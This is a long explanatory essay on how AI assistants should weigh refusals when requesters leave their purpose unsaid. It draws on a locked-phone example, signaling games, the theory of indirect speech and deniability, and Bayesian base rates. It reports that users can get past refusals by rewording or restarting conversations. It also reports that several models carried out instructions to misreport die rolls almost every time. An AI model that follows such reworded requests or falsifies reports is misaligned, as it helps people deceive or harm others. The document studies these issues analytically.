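# Refusal decisions when requesters hide intent behind indirect speech

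## Requests that leave their purpose unsaid

An indirect request does not state what the speaker wants or why they want it. People make such requests constantly, mostly out of tact, but sometimes because asking outright would be dangerous. Suppose a police officer stops a driver for running a red light and the driver asks, "Is there some way to take care of it here?" A corrupt officer will recognize the offer of a bribe, and an honest one may too, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove it because a driver who only hoped to pay the fine on the spot could have used the same words. *The logic of indirect speech*, by Pinker, Nowak and Lee, treats the driver's question as an "off-record" speech act, which gives the speaker deniability by hinting at a meaning they can later disown.

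Someone who wants an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to help with something harmful can word the request as an innocent person might, and the assistant has to answer or refuse without knowing which of them is asking. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and refusals have traditionally depended on a judgement about the user's intent. When the wording leaves that intent unclear, there is very little evidence on which to base the judgement.

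### A locked phone

Take someone who wants to get into a locked phone and asks an assistant how to do it. The request could arrive in three wordings:

- "How do I get into my ex's phone? I want to read her messages."
- "How do I get into a locked phone?"
- "I forgot the code to my own phone. How do I get in?"

The blunt wording about the ex more or less settles whether to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how its AI model Claude should behave, gives a similar pair of requests. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who adds that the knife is for killing their sister.

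A request to unlock a phone is harder to judge when it gives no purpose. Most people who type it presumably have an ordinary reason, such as forgetting a code or wanting the photographs from a dead parent's phone. Some have stolen the phone or want to read a partner's messages. The assistant has only one line of text to go on, whereas a clerk in a phone shop can look at the customer, ask for a receipt, or watch whether the customer's thumb unlocks the screen.

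A snoop can tell the story about the forgotten code as easily as the owner can, so it is limited evidence of who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users write about themselves, but still gives such claims some weight. An unverified reason can make a harmless reading of the request more or less likely, and a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows.

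Getting into a phone is also a *dual-use* request, one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, an announcement from August 2025, opens with another example, in which a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A request is bare because of its wording but dual-use because of its answer. Adding "my own phone" changes the wording, but the same instructions would work just as well on somebody else's phone.

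That gap between wording and answer causes trouble for models that learn to refuse by judging apparent intent. The research paper behind the announcement, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), describes two prompts that ask for the same information. OpenAI's o3 flatly refused one, but a model with the same kind of training may well answer the other because the prompt's wording isn't definitely malicious. The paper instead proposes safe completions, which help as much as they can while leaving out what would enable harm.

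*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that closely resembles the three phone wordings. It contains 115 tasks, each in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version, for a total of 805 prompts. The paper calls the ambiguous version "dual-use", which conflates the wording of a request with the answer to it. Neutral wording apparently takes some effort to write on purpose. The language model that drafted the ambiguous prompts kept making them obviously innocent or obviously malicious, so a second model had to classify the drafts and send back those that weren't ambiguous.

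The test covered twenty models, which often failed to stay safe across all three versions of a task. Small rewordings of an ambiguous prompt could also change a model's answer from safe to unsafe. The models averaged 0.48 on the ambiguous prompts, on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1 that gives unsafe answers a 0. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63, though stronger models have come out since. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a grader and one of the models tested, so small differences between models probably don't mean much. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss because it appears within single tasks where only the framing changes.

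### Politeness and disguise

Many indirect requests hide nothing. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the listener's abilities, but everyone at the table understands it as a request. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, points out that the speaker could not plausibly deny having asked for something, because every competent speaker of English recognises the formula. The request is therefore effectively on the record. A less formulaic hint, such as a remark that the chowder is pretty bland, is easier to ignore without refusing anyone. But both diners want salt, and neither has a motive worth concealing. Similarly, "I'm so sorry to bother you, but could you possibly tell me how to get into a locked phone?" is more courteous than the bare request, but neither version states a purpose.

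Disguising a request's topic is a different problem from leaving its purpose unsaid. A user might write the phone question in a cipher, ask for a short story in which a thief explains the method, or split the task into small questions that each look harmless. A more perceptive reader can work out what the user is asking for in these cases. Perceptiveness helps much less when the user asks the question openly but gives no purpose, because the reader already understands the request and still doesn't know whose phone it is.

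The bare request is also easier than the veiled bribe for someone with something to hide. The driver needs a corrupt officer to catch the hint, or no money changes hands. The instructions the snoop asks for work whether or not the assistant suspects anything, so a malicious user can just leave the purpose out and doesn't have to be good at hinting.

### The parts of a signaling game

Game theorists use the *signaling game* as a standard model for situations in which one side knows something the other has to guess. The side that knows, the sender, picks a message, and the receiver sees it and picks an action. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe a version with a benign and a malicious sender that fits the phone example almost unchanged.

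The sender's *type* is what the sender knows and the assistant does not, in this case whether the purpose is legitimate or malicious. Before reading the request, the assistant can know at most the *base rate*, the share of malicious senders among all who might send a request. Pawlick and colleagues write this as a prior probability p(θ), where θ is the type. The *message* is the wording, whether blunt, bare or with the story about the forgotten code. After reading it, the assistant forms a *posterior*, the probability that the sender is malicious given that wording. Bayes' law gives the posterior from the base rate and how often each type of sender would choose those words. The assistant then takes an *action*, which may be to answer, refuse, or do something in between, such as asking a question.

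Each side's payoff can depend on the type, the message and the action. The owner with the forgotten code wants the instructions, and the assistant's developer wants the owner to have them. The difficulty arises because the snoop wants them too. Since both types want the same action from the receiver, neither has any reason to choose a message that would get a refusal.

An *equilibrium* is a state in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. The version that Pawlick and colleagues use also requires the receiver's beliefs to be consistent with Bayes' law. In a *separating* equilibrium, legitimate and malicious senders use different messages, so the receiver can tell from the message which type sent it. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types use the same message, so the receiver learns nothing beyond the base rate. In intermediate cases, the message shifts the odds but doesn't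 reveal the type for certain.

Suppose assistants explained how to unlock a phone only to people who said they had forgotten the code to their own phone. At first, this claim might distinguish owners from snoops. But a snoop who was refused can make the same claim and get the instructions, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium. Once snoops start making the claim, assistants can't use it to tell them apart from owners, just as they couldn't with the bare request.

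In other signaling games, a listener can tell types of sender apart because one type can't afford to send the other's signal. A manufacturer of shoddy goods, for example, can't match a careful competitor's warranty, because the repairs would ruin the business. But anyone can type "I forgot the code" at no expense, and the assistant cannot check whether it's true. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk*. It can still inform a listener when both parties want roughly the same outcome, as the owner and the assistant do, but a snoop can send the same message.

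Pawlick and colleagues review a 2011 network security model by Carroll and Grosu in which a defender can disguise decoy computers as real ones and real ones as decoys. The model has no separating equilibrium because the defender never wants an attacker to know which is which, although some equilibria partly reveal the truth. In the phone case, one of the two types, the owner, would gladly reveal their identity, but cannot do so by typing a sentence that anyone else could type.

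The pure model doesn't fit perfectly, because not all real users choose their words strategically. Some send the blunt wording out of carelessness, or because they see nothing wrong with reading an ex's messages, so the wording gives the assistant some information that the model would rule out.

### Refusal policies and their two errors

Unlike a traffic officer, who deals with one driver at a time, an assistant gives its answer to everyone who sends the same words, because it has nothing else to tell them apart by. Its replies may vary at random between runs, but this variation is unrelated to who is asking. A *refusal policy* is a trained or written rule for treating everyone who sends the same words in the same context the same way.

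Developers write such rules and train models to follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced the latest version of its public description of model behaviour in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which stresses that models need to understand human intentions as well as the instructions they receive. Anthropic wrote its constitution both as a statement of ideals and as training material.

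In the definition, "the same context" includes earlier messages in the conversation and any instructions from the business that deploys the assistant. A user who sends the bare phone request after being refused the blunt one is therefore in a different context from a stranger who opens with the bare one. Anthropic allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of a conversation in which someone has announced a harmful purpose, even if the person then claims to have been joking. The snoop can get around this by starting a new conversation.

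Anthropic suggests that Claude choose a response by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find, so telling all of them which chemicals to keep apart, and why, gives those few very little *uplift*, meaning help beyond what they could have managed without Claude. A message that demands detailed step-by-step instructions for making the gas deserves more hesitation, because its phrasing points more clearly towards harm. Anthropic describes such decisions as "more like policies than individual choices", because Claude is in effect choosing one response for everyone who sends the message.

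A policy can go wrong by helping a malicious user or by refusing a legitimate one. The second error is called *over-refusal*. When both users send the same wording and the assistant can only answer or refuse, any policy will make one of these errors. Answering the bare phone request lets the snoop in along with the owners, while refusing it keeps the owners locked out too. Anthropic explicitly rejects the idea that refusing is automatically safe, because people lose information and support they had good reason to seek.

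Graders of AI models have started to count both errors on the same request. For ambiguous requests, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) classifies an answer as unsafe if its content would be harmful on the harmful reading, even if it includes a caveat or partial refusal. An answer that withholds help from the benign reading counts as over-refusal, even if it refuses only in part. An answer passes if it helps with the benign reading or asks a clarifying question. This standard is hard to meet in the locked phone case. If the owner and the snoop need the same steps to get in, an assistant can pass only by asking a clarifying question or by finding help that stops short of those steps and is still mostly useful to the owner.

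An assistant therefore has to decide how much it can infer about purpose from the words of such a request, and how to respond given that inference. Answering one question does not settle the other. Anthropic holds that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, and that others are fine to carry out even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Unlocking a phone falls somewhere between those extremes, so the assistant needs some idea of how likely the requester is to mean harm, as well as of the stakes.

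## Why speakers hint, and what makes a hint deniable

How much we can infer about someone from a veiled request depends on why people veil requests. Linguists have described in detail how speakers hint and how listeners work out what they mean, mostly assuming that the two are cooperating. If they are, hinting is odd, because a hint takes more effort than a plain request and the listener may miss it. Pinker and colleagues assume instead that the listener may turn out to be an opponent. Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and wonders whether to offer the officer a fifty-dollar bribe.

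### The driver's arithmetic

The driver doesn't know whether the officer who stopped him is honest. Let q be the share of officers who are. A bribe costs the driver c0, a ticket c1 and an arrest for bribery c2. The bribe has to cost less than the ticket, or no driver would offer one. The arrest has to cost more than the ticket, or every driver would offer a bribe.

The driver also chooses how direct to be. Directness, written d, depends on how many readings a remark has and what share of them amount to a bribe. It runs from 0, where he doesn't attempt a bribe, to 1, for an offer like "If you let me go, I'll give you $50." Asking whether there is some way to take care of it here falls in between, and "I've learned my lesson" is close to 0.

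The more direct the remark, the likelier an officer is to treat it as a bribe and act on it. Lh(d) is the probability that an honest officer acts, by making an arrest, and Lc(d) is the probability that a corrupt one acts, by taking the money. An officer who doesn't act writes the ticket. The driver's expected cost, y, is therefore:

y = q[c2·Lh(d) + c1(1 − Lh(d))] + (1 − q)[c0·Lc(d) + c1(1 − Lc(d))]

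The first bracket is his average cost if the officer is honest, and the second is his average cost if the officer is corrupt. The formula weights each by how common that kind of officer is.

Suppose both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same way, with a probability p that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The formula then shrinks to:

y = c1 + p[q·c2 + (1 − q)c0 − c1]

The driver controls nothing inside the bracket. He should keep quiet if it is positive, because any directness then costs him money, and be as blunt as he can if it is negative, because directness then saves him money. The sign changes at q = (c1 − c0)/(c2 − c0). Hinting is never the best choice, because it gives him a middling chance of something he should either avoid altogether or pursue outright.

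Suppose a driver facing a $200 ticket could offer the officer a $50 bribe, an arrest for bribery would cost $2,000, and half the officers are honest. Silence costs $200. A blunt offer costs $1,025 on average. A hint that either kind of officer has an even chance of acting on costs $612.50 on average, halfway between the two. A blunt offer and silence cost the same when 150/1,950 of officers, or about 7.7%, are honest, so the driver should take the ticket unless fewer than one officer in 13 is honest.

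### Why two thresholds make hinting pay

Now suppose the corrupt officer takes the money once a remark passes some threshold of directness, and the honest officer makes an arrest only at a higher threshold. With a remark between the two thresholds, the driver avoids a ticket if the officer is corrupt and gets an ordinary ticket if the officer is honest. The expected cost of such a remark is q·c1 + (1 − q)c0, or $125.

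| What the driver does | Cost with an honest officer | Cost with a corrupt officer | Expected cost if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Makes a blunt offer | $2,000 | $50 | $1,025 |
| Hints | $200 | $50 | $125 |

With thresholds this sharp, hinting is the best choice whatever the mix of officers, because at worst the driver gets the ticket he would have got by staying silent. He therefore doesn't need to know q, but he does need to know roughly where the thresholds lie, and real officers don't have sharp ones. Pinker and colleagues show that a hint can still be the best choice when officers respond gradually, provided that corrupt officers react at lower levels of directness than honest ones over an appreciable range.

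Even a small risk of arrest can make hinting a bad choice, though. In the example, the hint saves the driver $75 on average compared with silence, while an arrest would cost him $1,800 more than a ticket. If the chance that the honest officer arrests him over the hint is more than one in twelve, the driver does better to say nothing. He can reduce the risk by escalating gradually. He can remark on the beautiful morning, say he admires officers who do their duty, ask about giving to the police benevolent fund, and stop as soon as the officer's face hardens.

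Hinting works only if the honest officer needs more convincing to make an arrest than the corrupt officer needs to take the bribe. Both may be equally sure that they have heard a bribe. But some innocent drivers say the same things, so some arrests will fail, and a failed arrest can expose the officer to a charge of false arrest and his department to damages. A corrupt officer has to worry about sting operations, but he doesn't have to prove anything before he takes fifty dollars. The driver can deny his hint because some honest drivers also ask about settling things on the spot. If none did, the question would be as incriminating as a plain offer.

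The same reasoning applies where no law is involved. Pinker and colleagues cite a magazine writer whose editor sent him to bribe his way to tables at full restaurants. The assignment filled him with dread, and he fell back on indirect lines, such as wondering whether there might be a cancellation. On their account, the risk was embarrassment rather than arrest. The maitre d' might take an open offer of money badly, because he seats people as he pleases and the offer treats him as someone with a table to sell.

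### Testing the model on people

*Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) contrasts the model with politeness theory, developed by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In that theory, hinting is the most polite way to make a request. Requests should become more indirect when the listener is more powerful or socially distant, or when the imposition is bigger.

In their first experiment, 114 people completed an online questionnaire about four scenarios. A man wants to sleep with a woman at the end of a date, a driver wants to bribe an officer, a professor threatens a student with the loss of a scholarship unless she works in his lab, and a new employee at a finance firm needs help with a statistical analysis. Participants picked which of five wordings was closest to what the speaker would say: blunt, chummy, deferential, or one of two hints of different strength.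 The request for statistical help came in eight versions, which varied whether the listener was a supervisor, whether the two knew each other, and whether the job would take ten minutes or three hours.

Deferential wording, such as "I'm really sorry to bother you," was the most popular choice in all eight versions of the favour request, with a share of 34% to 60%, compared with 21% to 34% for hints. Politeness theory predicts hints when someone asks a near-stranger in charge for three hours of his time, but deference was more popular even then. In the other scenarios, hints got 91% for the sexual proposition, 86% for the threat and 58% for the bribe, although participants didn't, on the whole, see more power, distance or imposition in those scenarios than in the most demanding favour.

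Uncertainty about the size of the imposition may be what set the sexual proposition apart from the favour. When Lee and Pinker asked how much of an imposition each request would be, 48% of participants said they didn't know for the proposition, compared with 2% to 8% for the favour. The answer depends on whether the woman is interested, which is what the man is unsure of. The bribery result fits the model less well. Although bribery is the model's main example, about two in five participants expected the driver to offer the bribe in plain words.

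In the second experiment, participants imagined driving through a corrupt former Soviet republic with a guidebook that listed the share of honest officers and the price of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest. They then divided 100 points among four wordings of the offer. They shifted towards vaguer wordings as the share of honest officers rose, and became somewhat blunter when the ticket cost nine times as much as the bribe instead of twice as much. They also thought an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest over a veiled offer than a corrupt one was to accept it, as the model requires. The study was small, with usable answers from 23 of the 51 Harvard students who started the questionnaire. In a separate online sample, 83 people similarly thought a willing woman was more likely to take up a veiled sexual proposition than an unwilling one was to take open offence at it.

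One result doesn't fit. Participants often stayed fairly vague even when the guidebook said that every officer took bribes, so that bluntness carried no risk. In pilot runs they favoured the vaguest wording so strongly that Lee and Pinker added a backstory in which the driver had met the officer off duty in a bar the night before. They suspect that offering money to a man in uniform feels like an affront to his authority even when he is certain to take it.

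### Hints that fool nobody

The model depends on uncertainty. The driver doesn't know how the officer will respond, and the officer can't prove what the driver meant. But many hints are transparent. Adults understand that "Would you like to come up and see my etchings?" is a sexual invitation, yet it is easier to ask, and to turn down, than an explicit one.

Pinker and colleagues explain this mainly by the difference between what each person knows and what they know together. Suppose Harry asks Sally up to see his etchings and she says no. She knows he wanted sex, and he knows she turned him down. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the hint, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he missed her refusal. This uncertainty lets them stay friends. If he had asked her to come up and have sex, each would know that the other knew, and know that the other knew that they knew,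 and so on without end. This is *common knowledge*. When the boy in "The Emperor's New Clothes" shouts that the emperor is naked, he tells the crowd nothing they can't already see, but now everyone knows that everyone else has seen it too, so they can laugh.

They offer two further reasons for hinting. People may talk as though an audience were listening. A plain proposition means the same to anyone who hears about it later, whereas a hint depends on the tone of voice and how the evening had gone, so a speaker can hope that its meaning will be unclear to people who weren't there. People also seem to treat complete certainty as different from near-certainty. If two friends are content to leave their friendship alone until one of them removes all doubt, a hint leaves some doubt, so a denial has to be possible but doesn't have to be plausible.

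Lee and Pinker tested these ideas on 31 Harvard undergraduates, who read the bribe, the proposition and the threat in four wordings each and estimated what the characters would be thinking. All but one said that the officer would be 100% certain that a blunt offer was a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99%. The questionnaire may have encouraged this distinction, because it listed 99% and 100% as separate options, labelled "virtually certain" and "absolutely certain".

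The students also judged how sure the driver would be that the officer had understood, how sure the officer would be that the driver realised this, and so on through five levels. Their estimates stayed close to 100% for the blunt offer. For the hints, they fell with each level, and fell faster the vaguer the hint. Part of that fall comes from the calculation, because at the higher levels Lee and Pinker multiplied each estimate by those below it, and any estimate under 100% lowers the result. The steady estimates for the blunt offer are better evidence, because students judged that plain words would leave almost no doubt at any level, even though questions about what he thinks she thinks he thinks are hard to follow.

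The results gave the least support to the idea that speakers hint with an imagined audience in mind. A hint should become less clear as it passes from person to person, but participants thought that a friend who heard about the proposition second-hand would be *more* certain of what the man meant than the woman he had said it to. The other two scenarios showed similar trends. Lee and Pinker call this an anomaly and suggest that being present might mislead a person in a way that it wouldn't mislead an outsider. They correctly stress that blunt words left nobody in doubt, but these results give a speaker no reason to expect that outsiders will be slower than the listener to understand a hint.

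### Being sure without being entitled to act

A faint possibility of an innocent meaning doesn't always protect a speaker who hints. *Sounds of Silence* (2017), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, observes that if it did, insinuation would be a literal get-out-of-jail-free card. Lee and Pinker mention a television producer, Robert Halderman, who offered in 2009 to sell David Letterman a screenplay about Letterman's affairs with members of his staff. The police arrested him for attempted blackmail. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that hints protect speakers a good deal but don't give them blanket immunity, in conversation or in law. Listeners can hold a speaker to an unstated message if the only reasonable readings of the words commit the speaker to it.

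In many other cases, an innocent reading is unlikely but not unreasonable. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, imagines a driver called Bassa who tells an officer he has plenty of cash on him and asks if they could settle things right now. When the officer points out that bribery is illegal, Bassa says he only wanted to pay his fine. Bassa must have made his meaning clear, or a corrupt officer wouldn't have taken up the offer. When it is clear that someone has done something wrong, other people can normally hold him responsible. The puzzle is why the officer can't do that here.

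Peet answers that the officer can be very confident that Bassa is offering a bribe and still not know it. He compares the case to a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten bought tickets. There is a 99% chance that any given spectator climbed the fence, but most people would think it wrong to convict him on that figure alone, because he could easily be one of the ten. Likewise, a few drivers really are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside. The officer has never met Bassa and can't rule out that he is one of them. She can reasonably treat him with suspicion, and in most respects act as though he had offered a bribe, but she isn't in a position to hold him responsible for it.

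Others have taken related views. Elizabeth Fricker argued that a hint doesn't carry the authority of an outright statement, and Diana Mazzarella has described how speakers make a denial work by exploiting a listener's uncertainty about the context. In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler sets out and then criticises an account by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, who define deniability by what the listener may do. On their account, a speaker has deniability for a given listener and response if her denial leaves that listener without good enough grounds for that response. The definition is useful because it doesn't treat deniability as all or nothing. A remark can be deniable when the listener is deciding whether to arrest someone, but not when deciding whether to keep an eye on him.

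Dinges and Zakkou also separate deniability from being untouchable. Peet gives the example of a powerful executive who makes a lewd remark to an intern and winks. The intern knows what he meant but keeps quiet because the consequences of speaking up would be too severe for her.

Sam Berstler, a philosopher at MIT, thinks this leaves out how a group's unwritten rules can protect a speaker even when everyone knows what she meant. In one of her examples, Lucy glares at her rival Michael during a faculty meeting and says she is sure that nobody would ever dream of breaching confidentiality. Everybody understands that she is accusing him. But their department, like many groups, separates its official, courteous exchanges from an unofficial channel in which colleagues can be as spiteful as they like, provided that nobody brings the spite into the official one. If Michael replies that the accusation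 hurts him, he is the one who has broken the rule.

An open secret can also make a hint hard to challenge. A colleague mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities, and Mark, whose affair with a co-worker everyone knows about but nobody mentions, can't object without revealing that the remark could apply to him. In *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, an April 2026 article from MIT, Berstler compares such exchanges to the proxy battles of the Cold War, which let adversaries hurt each other without risking all-out conflict. She advises people targeted by such hints to get good at answering with hints of their own.

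Peet's kind of deniability applies to an AI assistant more easily than Berstler's. An assistant that receives a bare question about a locked phone is much like Bassa's officer, with only a few words from a stranger who might be the naive exception. The rules that constrain Michael exist because he and Lucy have to go on working together. An assistant has no such stake and could simply ask whose phone it is. It might hold back if its developer had trained it to avoid anything that sounded like an accusation, but the developer would have made that rule and could drop it.

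### Four audiences for one request

Deniability is always relative to somebody, so it matters whom a user is hiding his intent from. The assistant is the obvious candidate but in some ways the least important. If it refuses to help a man read his ex's messages, he is no worse off than before he asked, like a driver whose hinted bribe fails and who gets the ticket he would have got anyway. Nothing in the exchange itself corresponds to being arrested for bribery. Whether the assistant has anything like the two officers' thresholds depends on the response rule its developer has given it.

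The company that runs the assistant is closer to the honest officer, since it can close an account or, in a serious case, go to the police. Closing an account takes much less proof than a conviction does. The company may also see far more than one conversation. Peet's officer can't rule out the naive driver because she knows nothing else about him, but someone at the company may be able to see that the same account asked ten minutes earlier how to get into an ex's phone. The same question can therefore be deniable to an assistant that sees only the current chat and hardly deniable to a person who reads the whole history.

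A court might later read what a user wrote. Most spoken hints leave no record, so an officer testifying about a bribe has to rely on memory for the words, the tone and the corner of a fifty-dollar bill sticking out of the driver's wallet. A chat log, if the company has kept it, preserves the exact words and their order, which can hurt a user who said too much but help one who was careful. Berstler discusses *Bronston v. United States*, a 1973 perjury case in which Bronston was asked under oath if he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but concealed that he had had one himself. As a result of the case, misleading a court by implication is more or less legal in the United States as long as the words themselves are true.

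A log that contains only "How do I get into a locked phone?" likewise proves only that someone asked. Other evidence can incriminate the snoop, such as an angry message earlier in the chat or proof that he opened his ex's phone that same evening. Each fact rules out an innocent reading, and by Camp's standard he loses his deniability once no reasonable innocent reading is left. A court may also have to consider whether whoever supplied the instructions shares the blame under the law of complicity.

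### Hiding the purpose from oneself

The fourth audience is the speaker. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *An Indecent Proposal*, asked 155 people about four improper requests, such as bribing a maitre d', each in a direct and an indirect wording. Some participants imagined making the requests and others imagined a stranger making them. Participants thought that hinting would make it easier to get out of trouble if caught, which is consistent with the driver's arithmetic, and that it was more morally acceptable.

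When people said how likely they would be to make a request themselves, how permissible it seemed predicted their answers better than the chance of escaping blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.62 and 0.20). When they judged strangers, the chance of escaping blame was the better predictor (0.38, against 0.24 for permissibility). People assumed that others hint to avoid getting caught.

A second study, with 118 people, removed the listener. Participants read about someone who glances at another student's test and changes some answers, then rated how likely they would be "to check your answers" or "to cheat on the test". They judged the same act more permissible, and slightly more likely, under the softer description, "to check your answers". These are all answers about imagined behaviour, and people may not know what they would do.

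In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave participants a financial incentive to cheat. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 earned them five extra cents. The first experiment divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program do it. Of those three, one wrote a rule for each face of the die, another chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on, and the third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

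Among people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, about 50% of those who chose training examples and about 15% of those who set the dial. In a second experiment with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half chose it, and their results were almost the same. Turning a dial towards profit lets people cheat without mentioning a false report, even to themselves, whereas cheating by writing rules requires them to spell out that a 1 should become a 6.

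The 15% is close to chance. The dial had seven settings and only the one at the far end counted as honest, so people who picked at random would have scored about 14%. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues also analysed the die rolls that people caused the program to report, so the scoring alone can't explain the pattern. The rolls appeared on a screen, so participants may have suspected that the researchers could check them. The dial may have appealed partly because it let participants deny to the researchers that they had meant to cheat.

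The third experiment comes closest to typing a request to an assistant. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a language model. They reported that about 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and for machines. That share is similar to the one among people who had to write explicit rules, although people can be as vague in a text box as they can with a dial. Perhaps composing a sentence forces people to decide what they are asking for. The difference was also small in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, where people meant the machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and the human 85.0%.

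Independent readers judged that 40% of the die-roll instructions asked for cheating, 15 percentage points more than the writers did. The difference may partly reflect hints the writers didn't want to admit and partly the readers' suspicion.

The writers had no practical need to hint to the machine. When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time, whereas human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the die-roll and tax tasks. Those models are now well out of date, and a current assistant might refuse more often. But since blunt instructions worked, the people who were vague anyway were probably vague for the sake of someone other than the machine. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which is one reason to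 be careful with words. Chakroff and colleagues found another reason. A man who leaves his ex out of the question about the locked phone may be trying to get past the assistant, or he may just prefer not to see the whole sentence on the screen.

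## How much a request's wording reveals about its purpose

Whatever a man's reason for leaving his ex out of the question, the assistant sees the same eight words: "How do I get into a locked phone?" How far they should change its estimate of his purpose depends on who else types them. Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about locked phones mean harm, the odds that any one of them does are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. After reading a wording w, the assistant should multiply those odds by how much more often malicious senders use w than legitimate senders do:

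P(malicious | w) / P(legitimate | w) = [P(malicious) / P(legitimate)] × [P(w | malicious) / P(w | legitimate)]

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose one snoop in 20 sends the blunt request to read an ex's messages, but only one legitimate sender in 10,000 does, perhaps a novelist trying out a line of dialogue. The ratio is 500, which raises the odds of malice from 1:49 to 500:49 and the probability from 2% to about 91%.

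If half of the snoops and half of the legitimate senders use the bare request, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at the base rate of 2%. A more capable reader can't improve on that, because the ratio depends only on how often each group uses those words. Capability helps only when the groups' wording differs, even slightly, since a good reader might notice a phrase that snoops favour.

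A bare request can be mildly reassuring if some snoops are careless enough to use the blunt wording instead. Suppose 30% of snoops use the blunt wording, while the other 70% and every legitimate sender use the bare request. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7, and a bare request lowers the probability that the sender is a snoop from about 2% to 1.4%. This effect disappears once the careless snoops learn to reword their requests.

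### A good detector and a low base rate

Suppose a detector flags 95% of phone requests from people who intend to snoop and 5% of legitimate requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 of them malicious, it would flag 19 of the malicious requests and 49 of the 980 legitimate ones. Only 28% of the 68 flagged requests would be malicious, so refusing them all would turn away more than five legitimate users for every two malicious ones.

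If only 0.1% of senders are malicious, about 2% of those the same detector flags are malicious. Among 100,000 senders, it flags 95 of the 100 snoops and 4,995 other people. Its likelihood ratio is 19 at both base rates, but for a flagged sender to be as likely malicious as not, the ratio would have to be 49 at the higher rate and 999 at the lower one. At the lower rate, a detector that still caught 95% of snoops would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate senders.

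A flag is still useful. At the higher base rate, it raises the probability of malice from 2% to 28%, which might justify a closer look, and only one of the 932 unflagged senders is a snoop. But both base rates here are invented, and real ones are hard to get because a developer can count the requests about locked phones without knowing how many of the senders are snoops.

The detector's 95% and 5% also assume that snoops and legitimate senders write differently, so they wouldn't hold if everyone sent the bare request.

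### Understanding a hint, guessing a purpose and checking it

People often use "understanding the user's intent" to mean several different things. Suppose someone writes, "My sister's phone is locked and I'm going round in circles here." A reader who realises that the writer wants instructions has understood a hint. A reader who estimates how likely the sister is to object is guessing the writer's purpose, and calling her would be a way to verify that guess. Unlike a driver hinting at a bribe, a snoop gains nothing by leaving clues to his purpose.

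An *implicature* is a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating it. To test how well models recognize implicatures, Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots and asked 51 people and five models whether each sender mainly wanted information, guidance or a response to a feeling. GPT-4o gave the most common human answer for 26 of the messages and GPT-4 for 22. GPT-3.5 did so for 10, about as many as random guessing would. For a typical message, 72% of the people chose the most common answer, and for one message only 43% did, so a model that departs from the majority isn't always wrong.

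Newer tests are harder. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) showed people and models short exchanges, each with a meaning that one speaker might have implied. In one exchange, Bo offers help and Aya replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. In two-line exchanges written for research, people recognised 91% of the implied meanings, and the best model, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on, recognised 81%. In excerpts from real telephone conversations, people recognised 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%. The other leading models in the comparison scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

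The models' correct answers may also make them look more capable than they are. When someone says that "some" places charge tax, listeners infer that not all do. Two models got every item of this kind right even without seeing what the speaker had said, presumably because "not all" is usually a correct guess.

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question's wording the same and changed the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks a daughter who is playing a video game, but an admission when a panicked student asks her classmates. On 400 difficult items with five possible answers each, people averaged 88% and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 67%. The selection of items probably widened that gap. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, and they picked the difficult ones partly because models had disagreed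 with people.

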